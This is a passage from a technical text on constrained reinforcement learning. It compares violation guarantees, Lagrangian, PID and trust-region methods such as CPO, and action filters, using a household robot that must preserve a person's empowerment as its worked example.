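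Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, prove that one of their methods keeps total violation bounded however long training lasts. They measure total violation as $\big(\sum_t (J_c(\pi_t)-d)\big)_+$, where the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Because the plus sign is outside the sum, negative terms can cancel positive ones, so the robot in the example has a violation of zero.

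Cancellation matters in practice because common methods swing back and forth across the limit. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that earlier bounds for methods with Lagrange multipliers hold only with cancellation, because these swings keep individual policies from getting close to compliance. In the experiments of *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), a higher learning rate made the swings faster but no smaller, so the violations added up in proportion to the length of training. These plain methods still scored better on the signed sum than the stabilised versions, which were safer.

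### Total violation grows slowly

$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_t) - d\big)$$

Here the maximum is inside the sum, so every bad session counts in full and later sessions above the floor cannot offset it. The robot in the example scores 100. A method passes if $V_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, so that violations become rarer or smaller. The assistant may still treat a person badly at the start.

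Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, compare the known bounds. The constants differ between methods, so growth is easier to compare than totals:

| Bound on total violation, ignoring logarithms | Growth of the bound when training is ten times longer | Covers the last policy? |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{T}$ | 3.2 times | No |
| $T^{6/7}$ | 7.2 times | Yes |
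| $T^{0.93}$ | 8.5 times | Yes |
| Near-constant (FlexDOME, their own method) | Almost none | Yes |

FlexDOME trains against a limit stricter than the real one, and the margin between the two shrinks as the robot learns. The margin falls as $t^{-1/6}$, so after a million sessions it is a tenth of its original size, apart from a logarithmic factor. Earlier proofs used the sum of all the margins to offset the total error, which doesn't help when a violation in one session can't be cancelled by slack in another. Zuo and colleagues instead choose the margin so that in late sessions it covers nearly all of that session's error. They also add terms that damp the swings during training. They prove that, for suitable settings, the policy eventually stops violating the real limit, while its reward comes as close to the best as the designer likes.

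With this guarantee, regret is of order $T^{5/6}$, well above the usual $\sqrt{T}$, and early violations can be large. The robot begins by acting at random with a Lagrange multiplier of zero, and the proof allows the largest possible violation in every session up to a certain point. That point does not depend on $T$, but its formula contains the ninth power of the number of steps in a session, which is about 2 million for sessions of only five steps. This is an upper bound, and the method did far better in tests, with violations near zero on small random problems with 20 states. However, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 0.00001 in those tests because the theoretical one was too cautious, so the tests provide little evidence about the schedule they proved safe.

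Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, also tighten the limit at first and loosen it over time. They admit in a footnote that even under such a guarantee "an agent can violate constraints in the initial learning periods". The "zero" in the title is a fixed total of violations divided by the length of an ever longer training run. They also assume that the starting state of the robot's environment stops mattering in the long run, which is false if a door can lock permanently.

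Slow growth in violations may also be the best achievable result. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) studies constraints that apply at each step and proves that any method with sublinear regret on every problem must incur violations of at least order $\sqrt{ST}$ on some problems, where $S$ is the number of states. To do better, a method needs some information about the problem in advance.

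### Every policy complies in expectation

$$\Pr\big(J_c(\pi_t) \le d \;\text{ for every } t = 1,\dots,T\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The probability $\delta$ covers the whole of training, so with $\delta = 1\%$ there is a 99% chance that no policy ever exceeds the limit. A person can still have bad days under this guarantee, because the limit applies to each policy's average day. Constrained policy optimization, a trust-region method described in the next section, gives a looser bound on each update.

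Liu and colleagues prove this guarantee for a robot that begins with a policy known to be safe. The robot follows that policy until it has enough data to be confident of its cost. It then chooses the most promising policy among those that would comply even if costs were the highest consistent with the data.

Stradi and colleagues use a coin toss instead. Before each session the robot picks a policy it would like to try and works out a pessimistic cost $w$ for it. If $w$ is above the limit, the robot uses the safe starting policy, whose cost is $\beta$, with probability

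$$\lambda = \frac{w-d}{w-\beta}.$$

Suppose the limit is 5 bit-steps a day, the starting policy costs 1, and the new policy could cost 21. Then $\lambda = 16/20 = 0.8$, and the expected cost is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 21 = 5$, which equals the limit. The robot therefore complies in expectation in every session, but on an average of one day in five the person may get a policy that costs over four times the limit. A designer who finds that unacceptable must require each policy to meet the limit on its own, without averaging over the coin toss.

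The coin toss has another weakness for an empowerment floor. As in the example of the two call buttons, a person who does not know which policy the robot is using today may have less control than either policy would give her. A light on the robot showing the result of the toss would restore her control.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, work out what the promise costs in reward. Let $\rho_0$ be the gap between the limit and the starting policy's cost, and $\rho$ the largest gap any policy can achieve. The coin-toss method has a regret of order $\sqrt{T}/\rho_0$. Their new method first searches for a policy with a larger gap, without breaking the limit on the way, and then uses that one as its safe policy. Its regret is of order

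$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{\rho_0\,\rho}.$$

If the limit is 5, the starting policy uses 4 of it, and the robot could use none by staying on its charger, then $\rho_0$ is 1 and $\rho$ is 5. Over 10,000 sessions, the two expressions come to 100 and about 20. Zuo and Stradi prove that no method with the same guarantee can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

A strict floor therefore makes learning harder. A shortfall cannot go below zero, so $\rho$ cannot exceed the limit, and cutting the limit from 5 to 1 makes the main term at least five times larger.

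These proofs allow the robot's chores to change from day to day, but they assume that its surroundings always respond in the same way. The person is part of those surroundings, so if she stops trying to use the corridor because the robot keeps blocking it, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Every step complies

$$\Pr\big(E(s) \ge F(s) \;\text{ at every step of every session}\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

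Here $F(s)$ is the floor for state $s$. If $\delta$ is above zero, the guarantee allows a small chance that human empowerment falls below the floor, by any amount, while $\delta = 0$ rules this out.

As with the probability limits in the previous section, how strict a given $\delta$ is depends on the period it covers. Here it covers the whole of training, so keeping it at 1% for a thousand sessions of a thousand steps each requires a risk per step of about one in a hundred million. The robot cannot establish such a low risk by trial and error, because it would need hundreds of millions of steps without a violation to be reasonably sure of it.

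*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) guarantees safety at a chosen level, based on a prior belief about how the environment behaves, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that belief. Enforcing the exact safety constraint is computationally intractable in general, so the method enforces a stricter one that is easier to compute.

### Two controls that look alike

A robot finds two switches on a wall that it cannot tell apart by observation. One opens a person's door, which she wants. The other locks it permanently.

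Suppose two homes differ only in which switch locks the door. Until the robot presses a switch, it sees the same things in both homes, so it behaves the same way in both. Let $p_L$ and $p_R$ be the probabilities that its first press is on the left switch and on the right switch, so the probability that it ever presses one is $p = p_L + p_R$. It locks the person in with probability at least $p_L$ in one home and at least $p_R$ in the other, so the risk is at least $p/2$ in at least one of them. To guarantee zero violations in both homes, the robot must never press either switch, which means it can never open the door.

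*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) discusses a general version called the Heaven or Hell problem, where one action brings unlimited reward and the other unlimited loss. With a 2-bit floor, a person can be at most 2 bits below it at any one step, but a door that stays locked adds 2 bits at every later step, so the total shortfall is also unlimited.

Knowing that doing nothing is safe does not solve the problem, because an agent that never acts avoids harm but learns nothing. In Liaw and Plaut's model, an agent either abstains, which earns zero, or follows an existing policy that works in familiar situations but may fail badly elsewhere. They consider a case where every situation is far from familiar and average over two equally likely worlds, one where acting is good and one where it is very harmful. Over 1,000 rounds, in suitable units, an agent that ever acts loses at least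 499.5 on average compared with the best choice in each world, and an agent that never acts loses at least 500.

### Knowledge that removes the problem

Telling the robot which switch locks the door removes the problem. An accurate model also removes it, because the robot can press both switches in simulation. A simulator that omits the lock would be worse than none if the designer trusted it. A person who knows the house can also identify the switch, if the robot asks before it presses anything.

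Known safe actions help when harm grows gradually. Liaw and Plaut assume that similar situations bring similar rewards, so their agent can start where it knows the policy works and avoid regions where the evidence already suggests harm. A robot could learn this way how close to a doorway it can park. This does not work for the switches, because there is no intermediate step between pressing and not pressing. The amount of experience needed also rises exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation.

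A safe starting policy is the most common assumption in this literature. Stradi and colleagues say that a "do-nothing" policy is often available. It is always available if the cost counts only the shortfall the robot causes, because a robot that never acts causes none. This does not mean that a robot can safely stop anywhere, such as in a doorway.

However, a safe starting policy solves the two-switch problem only on average. Liaw and Plaut point out that the guarantees built on it also require a bound on the harm in any one step. Suppose the limit is a loss of 5 bit-steps a day, the starting policy causes no loss, and a day has 1,000 steps. If the robot locks the person in, she loses 2 bits at every step, or 2,000 bit-steps in total. The coin-toss formula gives $\lambda = 1995/2000$, so the robot may press the switch with probability 1/400 each day and still comply every day. Over 400 days,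 the chance that it locks her in is about 63%. The formula also counts only one day of confinement, because the model resets the home before each session.

### Matching the guarantee to the harm

The right guarantee depends on how long a harm lasts and whether anyone can undo it. The table below omits the signed average because it is not adequate for any harm to a real person. Slow growth is not enough either. A bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ gives no figure for the first hundred sessions, so the designer should ask for an actual number.

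| Harm | Example | Weakest acceptable guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None to a real person | The robot trains only in a simulator | The final policy complies, as a single policy and not an average |
| Brief and reversible | It parks in the corridor for a few steps, then moves | Total violation, without cancellation, stays below a number fixed in advance |
| Lasting but reversible | It leaves a crate in the corridor overnight | Every policy complies in expectation, without the help of a coin toss |
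| Brief but with irreversible results | It blocks the way out during a fire | Every step complies with high probability over the whole of training |
| Lasting and irreversible | It locks a door that nobody can open | Every step complies with certainty, because the robot knows the dangerous action before training starts |

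## Updating the policy with multipliers and trust regions

After choosing a cost, a limit and a guarantee to aim for, the designer must decide how to update the policy. Lagrangian methods subtract the cost from the reward, weighted by a multiplier that they adjust during training. Trust-region methods restrict how far each update can move the policy, which reduces how much the cost can rise. Both control a policy's expected cost, so a violation here is again the amount by which that cost exceeds the limit $d$.

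### Putting a price on cost

A Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $J_r$ is the policy's expected reward, $J_c$ its expected cost and $\lambda$ the Lagrange multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violating the constraint. Each round of training has four steps:

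1. Run the current policy $\pi_k$ for a batch of sessions and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate its average cost $J_c(\pi_k)$ from the batch.
3. Change the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
4. Change the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. Any ordinary training method can do the third step. A common choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), and researchers call the combination PPO-Lagrangian.

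Suppose that blocking the corridor during a chore earns the robot 1 extra unit of reward per session and reduces the person's empowerment by 1 bit. The limit on this loss is 0.1 bits per session. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0, its step size is 0.1, and each batch has 100 sessions. For simplicity, assume also that the policy always picks the option with the higher reward after subtracting $\lambda$ times the empowerment loss in bits. The robot then blocks the corridor whenever $\lambda$ is below 1.

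In the first batch the multiplier is 0, so the robot blocks the corridor in all 100 sessions. The share of sessions in which the person is below her floor is 1, which is 0.9 over the limit, so the multiplier rises by $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. At that rate it takes 12 batches to exceed 1, and by then the person has been below her floor in 1,200 sessions. Once the robot leaves the corridor open, the share is 0.1 under the limit, so the multiplier falls by only 0.01 per batch.

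| Batch | Price during the batch | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | Rises from 0 to 0.99 | Blocked |
| 13 to 21 | Falls from 1.08 to 1.00 | Open |
| 22 | 0.99 | Blocked |
| 23 to 31 | Falls from 1.08 to 1.00 | Open |

From batch 13 onwards, the robot blocks the corridor in one batch out of ten, so its average cost settles at exactly the limit. This is the signed average from the previous section, and it has the same weakness. No single policy has a cost equal to the limit, because each one blocks the corridor either always or never. The first 1,200 sessions also keep the average high for a long time. After 100 batches, the robot has blocked the corridor in 20 of them, still twice the limit.

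The initial violations result from how the multiplier is set. It starts at zero and equals $\alpha$ times the total excess over the limit, summed across batches. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the multiplier reaches 1 only after the excess totals 10 bits, which is 1,000 bit-sessions at 100 sessions per batch. A step size of 1 would cut this to 100 bit-sessions. One blocked batch adds 90, so the robot would block the corridor for two batches, an excess of 180 bit-sessions.

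*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar relation for a method in which a network sets a separate multiplier for each state. While the constraint is active, the violation in a state equals the change in its multiplier divided by a penalty factor. The method therefore increases the penalty factor when violations persist. Separate multipliers suit a floor that must hold in each state, but the network has to learn all of them.

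### Why the price lags

A real policy shifts gradually from one option to the other over many updates, which adds a second delay to the delay in the multiplier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the result with control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and cruise control. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit. By then the multiplier is too high, and it pushes the cost well below the limit. The multiplier then falls until the cost has climbed back to the limit, and the cycle repeats. When Stooke and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons, the cost and the multiplier oscillated in this way throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

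A larger step size for the multiplier shortens the first violation but can make the swings worse, while a smaller one slows the swings and prolongs the violations. Convergence proofs don't help much with this choice because they have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, as Stooke and colleagues point out. Many policies may therefore break the limit before the multiplier takes full effect.

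An obvious remedy is to start with a high multiplier. In the corridor example, a starting value of 2 keeps the corridor open from the first session, but the multiplier falls by only 0.01 per batch. The robot therefore needs about 100 batches, or 10,000 sessions, before it uses any of its allowance under the constraint. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports a test with a starting value of 1,000 on its simplest simulated robot. The robot respected the limit, but its reward could be substantially lower.

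Someone whose main concern is the floor may accept the lost reward. Achiam and colleagues have a better objection, which is that the right multiplier can change during training. Suppose the household robot's multiplier has settled near 1, and the robot then learns a faster way of cleaning that makes blocking the corridor worth 3 units of reward instead of 1. The multiplier now has to rise above 3, which takes another 22 or 23 batches with the corridor blocked. Starting with a high multiplier doesn't prevent this, because it will have fallen to near 1 long before the change.

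### Correcting the price with a PID controller

The plain multiplier update responds only to the accumulated excess. Engineers call this integral control. Stooke and colleagues add a term for the current excess and a term for how fast the excess is changing, which makes the multiplier a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. In simplified form, with $e_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$,

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\,e_k + K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Big).$$

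The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. Keeping only the middle term gives essentially the original method, with $K_I$ as the step size.

The proportional term $K_P\,e_k$ raises the multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and removes that increase as soon as the cost falls back to the limit. Stooke and colleagues show that plain Lagrangian training follows the equation of an oscillating spring, and that the proportional term acts like friction. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before it reaches the limit, but they warn that this term can be unstable. On the button-pressing task, the corrected multiplier damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations.

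The correction does less to reduce the total amount of harm. Adding a proportional term with $K_P = 1$ to the corridor example cuts the longest run of blocked batches from 12 to 2. But the multiplier drops as soon as the corridor is open, so the robot then alternates between blocking it and leaving it open. It blocks the corridor in 14 of the first 27 batches, compared with 13 under the plain method. A real policy would alternate less abruptly, but the accumulated excess would still have to supply the whole multiplier once the constrained quantity settled at its limit, because the proportional and derivative terms are zero there. Damping helps indirectly, because it lets a designer use a larger $K_I$ before the swings become too large.

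Later tests are less favourable to PID than the original ones. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers, even after considerable tuning. In one task, where a simulated car drives to a series of goals, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without it. But PID did worse in the worst 1% of sessions, where the cost was at least 83, compared with at least 64 without it.

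Tuning gets harder with several constraints, as in a household where each person has her own floor. *LOCU* (2026) tested a range of PID settings on a task with coupled constraints, where one policy update affects several costs at once. Only a narrow part of that range kept the costs steadily near their limits.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) corrects the lag by accounting for how steeply the cost changes with the policy. If the cost is 4 above the limit and falls by 4 for each unit of movement in the policy's parameters, the limit is about 1 unit away. If it falls by only half a unit, the limit is 8 units away and a weak correction would take a long time. The method temporarily increases the multiplier by enough to move the policy a chosen fraction of this distance. The increase disappears once the policy complies, so it does not change which policy is best. In the paper's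 navigation and locomotion tests, policies returned to the limit faster than with other Lagrangian and penalty methods. But the correction starts only after the policy exceeds the limit, so it shortens violations without preventing the first one.

### How constrained policy optimization works

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, computes the multiplier from scratch at every update. It also predicts a new policy's constraint value before the robot tries that policy.

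The prediction uses the cost advantage $A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)$, which is how much more future cost action $a$ brings in state $s$ than the current policy's average choice there. In a state next to the corridor, parking has a positive advantage and driving on has a negative one. CPO estimates a new policy's cost with a surrogate:

$$\hat{J}_c(\pi) = J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\; a \sim \pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big].$$

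The surrogate uses actions from the new policy but states from the old one, weighted towards those the old policy visits early in a session. CPO can therefore compute it from past sessions. The surrogate is accurate when the two policies visit similar states, but it can be badly wrong if the new policy takes the robot to states it rarely visited before. It also treats the cost as fixed, which is wrong if the empowerment cost depends on the robot's policy.

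The trust region keeps the two policies close. CPO measures their difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as their action probabilities move apart. The full update is

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\; a \sim \pi}\big[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{J}_c(\pi) \le d, \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta,$$

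where $A_r$ is the reward advantage, $\bar{D}_{KL}$ is the average divergence over the states the old policy visits, and $\delta$ is now the size of the trust region instead of a probability.

Solving this exactly for a neural network is impractical, so CPO approximates the reward and the cost as straight lines near the current policy, and the divergence as a quadratic. Consider a policy with two parameters, $x$ for how readily the robot parks in the corridor and $y$ for how fast it drives. A unit increase in either raises the reward by 1, and a unit increase in $x$ also raises the cost by 20. The current cost is 4 and the limit is 5. If the two parameters affect the action probabilities equally, a trust region of 0.01 gives

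$$\max\; \Delta x + \Delta y \quad \text{subject to} \quad 20\,\Delta x \le 1, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2\big) \le 0.01.$$

Without the cost constraint, the best update would raise each parameter by 0.1. The constraint limits $\Delta x$ to 0.05, so CPO uses the rest of the trust region to raise $y$ by about 0.13. The robot still gets 91% of the unconstrained gain in reward, mostly by driving faster.

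The straight-line approximation may be wrong, so CPO then runs a line search. It recomputes the surrogate cost and the divergence for the proposed policy, and if either is too high, it tries shorter and shorter steps in the same direction. This check uses data the robot already has, so it cannot detect errors in the surrogate.

Now suppose the current cost is 9. To get back to 5, $x$ would have to fall by 0.2, but the trust region allows a change of at most 0.14. No update satisfies both constraints, so CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces the cost as far as the trust region allows. The cost falls to about 6.2, and the next update can bring it within the limit. By then, the robot has run one batch of sessions with the policy at 9 and another with the policy at about 6.2, both above the limit.

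Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. They train a small network to predict the chance that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, and add that chance to the cost. The cost then rises before the robot enters an unsafe state. For an empowerment floor, a designer could train such a network to predict whether the person's empowerment will fall below 2 bits within the next 20 steps.

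### What the guarantee is worth

Proposition 2 of the CPO paper bounds the cost of the policy after an update:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. Suppose a switch permanently locks a person's door, and a robot that never touched the switch under the old policy now presses it 0.5% of the time when next to it. Once the door is locked, the person loses 2 bits of empowerment at every later step, a discounted total of 200 if $\gamma$ is 0.99, so $\varepsilon$ is $0.005 \times 200 = 1$.

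With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound allows an excess of

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}400.$$

But if the cost at each step is 0 or 1, the discounted total can't exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, even if every step is a violation. The bound therefore permits every possible policy. Other settings give the following results:

| Trust region $\delta$ | Discount factor $\gamma$ | Excess allowed if $\varepsilon = 1$ | Largest possible total of a 0-or-1 cost |
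|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 (the 2017 experiments) | 5,600 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1,400 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 140 | 100 |
| $5 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.99 | 1 | 100 |

To bring the excess down to 1, the designer needs a trust region of about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. With a trust region of 0.01, the old and new policies may choose different actions up to 7% of the time on average. With one of $5 \times 10^{-9}$, they may differ on up to about one in 20,000 actions. Each update would be about 1,400 times smaller, so the robot would need roughly 1,400 times as many updates, each with its own batch of sessions, to move its policy the same distance.

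The value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the task and usually shrinks with the update. With the usual settings, the bound rules nothing out unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.07. The trust region does not ensure that $\varepsilon$ is this small, because it limits the average change over all states, while $\varepsilon$ depends on the worst state. For example, an update can leave a robot's behaviour the same almost everywhere but change it completely next to one switch.

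CPO won't necessarily exceed the limit by 1,400, because the bound covers the worst case, in which every source of error goes the wrong way. The bound also applies to each update separately, so the allowed excess does not build up over training. Achiam and colleagues first derived a stricter update, which adds a penalty for the worst-case error to the surrogate cost and keeps every policy within the limit if the first one is. They replaced it because its steps would be too small in practice. At usual settings, a designer therefore can't promise anyone the figure the bound gives, but the guarantee is still a reason to expect small updates to be safer.

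Proposition 2 also assumes exact averages, but CPO estimates them from a batch. In one of the 2017 tasks, a batch held about 50 full-length sessions. If the cost of a session has a standard deviation of 20, the average of 50 sessions has a standard error of about 2.8, so a policy with a true average cost of 12 would appear to meet a limit of 10 in about one batch out of four. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If the robot locks a door in one session out of 400, about 88% of 50-session batches will include no such session.

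The proposition also holds only if some update satisfies both constraints, and an untrained policy may be too far above the limit for one to exist. This is common unless the designer supplies a safe starting policy, because neural networks usually start from random values. The bound does not apply during recovery steps.

### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots in two tasks. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. The strip has no walls, so the robot learns where it ends only from the cost of 1 for each step outside. In Gather, the robot earns 10 for each green apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each red bomb.

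The robots were a point that slides around a plane, a four-legged "ant" and, for Circle only, a simple humanoid. In Circle, the cost limit was 5 for the point and 10 for the ant and humanoid. In Gather, it was 0.1 for the point and 0.2 for the ant. Achiam and colleagues trained the point with 5 random seeds per task and the others with 10. They compared their method with primal-dual training (their name for the Lagrangian method) using the same trust region, and with a method that ignored the constraint. The unconstrained method exceeded the limit in every task, so the constraints conflicted with the reward.

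CPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit for the point robot and close to it for the others. Primal-dual training usually met the limit by the end, but it often overcorrected or undercorrected along the way. In Ant-Circle, it kept the cost close to the limit until about the 350th update, when the ant learned to run. The cost then spiked because running required a larger multiplier, and the multiplier rose too slowly. With about 200 sessions per update, the spike came after some 70,000 sessions of mostly good behaviour, so a designer who had stopped monitoring by then would have missed it.

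Fixed multipliers did worse in the same task. With a multiplier of 1, the robot ignored the strip, and with a multiplier of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

These results favour CPO, but with some caveats. Outside Point-Gather, the main training curves plot the cost with the shaping term added, because CPO was constraining that sum. In a separate comparison using the true cost, shaping almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and CPO was close to the limit even without it. The curves also average over seeds and sessions, so they don't show the cost of the worst session. Finally, the simulated costs are simple. A robot finds out at once that it has left the strip, but it may not know that a person has lost a way out of the room.

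In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) describes how results on the Safety Gym benchmark showed CPO's limits and led him and his colleagues to the PID method. A later section covers those results.

### What later methods repair

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO) that a robot that ignores reward during recovery may learn slowly. To address this, PCPO first takes the best step for reward, without regard to cost, and then moves the policy to the nearest point that satisfies the approximate cost constraint. The robot acts only after this adjustment, so it never uses the intermediate policy.

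In the example with two parameters and a cost of 9, the first step raises $x$ and $y$ by 0.1 each. The second lowers $x$ to 0.2 below its original value and leaves $y$ unchanged. The predicted cost is now 5, and the robot drives faster. CPO needed two updates to get back to the limit. However, the policy has moved 0.22, well beyond the trust region's radius of 0.14, and the approximations are less reliable there. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues prove a bound for this case that gets looser as the starting violation grows. Here it allows 1.7 times as much excess as the bound for a policy that starts within the limit.

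They ran PCPO five times on each of several tasks, including two traffic management tasks. At equal reward, it accumulated 66 times less violation than CPO in Point-Circle and 15 times less in Point-Gather. They used a trust region of 0.0001 for all methods, a hundred times smaller than in 2017. With a discount factor of 0.99, even this setting leaves a bound of 140, as in the table above, so the evidence for PCPO is experimental too. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that PCPO does not consistently outperform CPO.

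That paper introduces FOCOPS, which addresses CPO's approximation errors. These come from three places: the limited sample of sessions, the straight-line and quadratic approximations, and the approximate inversion of a very large matrix. FOCOPS avoids the last two by first solving for the best policy without requiring it to be a neural network. The solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{A_r(s,a) - \lambda A_c(s,a)}{\tau}\Big),$$

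where $\tau$ controls how far the policy moves. Actions that bring reward become more likely and actions that bring cost become less likely. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate this ideal policy.

If the current policy complies, CPO's worst-case bound holds for the ideal policy, but only approximately for the network that imitates it. Computing the correct $\lambda$ takes too much computation, so FOCOPS adjusts it from batch to batch with nearly the same rule as a Lagrangian method, and the lag can return. In tests where simulated robots had to walk below a speed limit, FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO and two Lagrangian methods on most tasks. One robot started above its limit and slowed to within it after a number of updates, without a special recovery step.

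*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to work from any starting policy. It lets the policy exceed the limit but subtracts a fixed penalty $\sigma$ from the reward for every unit of excess, so an update that fits the trust region always exists. If $\sigma$ is at least as high as the correct multiplier, the best policy is the same as in the original problem. In the corridor example the correct multiplier is 1, so with any higher $\sigma$ the robot loses more reward than it gains by blocking, from the first update. The designer needs only an upper bound on how much reward a bit of the person's empowerment is worth to the robot, which is easier to find than the exact value.

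The FCPO method comes with a proof that violations never grow from one update to the next, but the proof covers an idealised version with very small steps. The practical version uses a trust region, and its bound contains the same large term as CPO's, plus whatever excess the update could not remove.

Sun and colleagues compared five methods on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. After training, FCPO's average cost was below the limit in six tasks and about 30 and 31 in the other two, where robots drive to goals among obstacles. FCPO also earned the highest reward in all eight, but small differences may be unreliable because the table gives identical figures for CPO and another method on one task, which looks like a copying error. Costs also varied a lot around the averages. In one Circle task, FCPO's average cost was 13.7 with a standard deviation of 23, which suggests that some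 individual evaluations were well above 25.

These repairs bring a policy back to the limit faster or make each update more accurate. They still need sessions to estimate the cost, and a robot that has never pressed the switch has no data about what the switch does.

### How failure shows in training curves

A designer should plot the cost, the reward and the multiplier against the number of sessions. The cost curve alone can reveal a violation, but finding the cause usually requires the other two curves.

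| What the curves show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The cost swings around the limit, and the multiplier peaks as the cost comes back down | The price lags behind the policy | Add a proportional term |
| The cost stays far below the limit, the reward is flat and the multiplier is high | The price started too high or overshot | Lower the starting price, if the spare cost is worth using |
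| The cost spikes just as the reward jumps | The robot has learned a profitable new behaviour | Return to the previous policy and raise the price before continuing |
| The cost falls slowly while the reward stays flat, under CPO | Most updates are recovery steps | Begin with a safe starting policy |
| Isolated tall spikes appear under a trust-region method | Updates are too large or batches too small | Shrink the trust region and use more sessions per batch |

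Several of these patterns appear in Sun and colleagues' comparison. FOCOPS's cost spiked repeatedly in both Circle tasks, exceeding 100 in some sessions against a limit of 25. Sun and colleagues attribute the spikes to updates that overshot the limit. The PID method complied quickly on a simple walking task but alternated between compliance and violation on harder ones. CPO rarely exceeded the limit after its early exploration, but it sometimes earned far less reward. With a swimming robot, for example, it earned 39 while FCPO earned 147.

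Averaging over runs can hide all of this. Suppose five training runs have a cost limit of 5, and each has a cost of 25 in one batch out of five and zero in the rest. If the bad batches fall at different times, the average curve is flat at exactly 5. The designer should therefore plot every run separately, without smoothing, along with the worst sessions in each batch. Belouadah and colleagues also report how often a policy violates the limit and how long it takes to recover, and both figures remain more informative after averaging than the cost itself does.

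Even a perfect plot shows a problem only after it has happened, because each point summarises a completed batch. With 100 sessions per batch, a designer who stops training at the first bad reading has still let the robot block the corridor for up to 100 sessions.

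## Blocking harmful actions before they are taken

Multipliers and trust regions correct a policy after its harm has been measured over a batch of sessions. A filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces the harmful ones before the robot moves. Even an untrained policy can then be safe to run, as long as the designer knows enough in advance to build the filter.

Filters differ in what the designer must know and how far ahead they look. In this section, a violation is one step spent below the floor, except where a study counts crashes or whole episodes.

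### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a safety layer to the end of the policy. It needs a safety signal, which is a number the robot can measure and must keep at or below a limit $C$, such as the temperature in a data centre. A small network predicts how an action $a$ will change the signal $\bar c$:

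$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a,$$

where $g(s)$ is the signal's sensitivity to each part of the action. If the proposed action $\mu(s)$ would take the signal over the limit, the layer replaces it with the closest action that complies according to the prediction:

$$a^* = \mu(s) - \lambda^* g(s), \qquad \lambda^* = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^\top \mu(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\Big).$$

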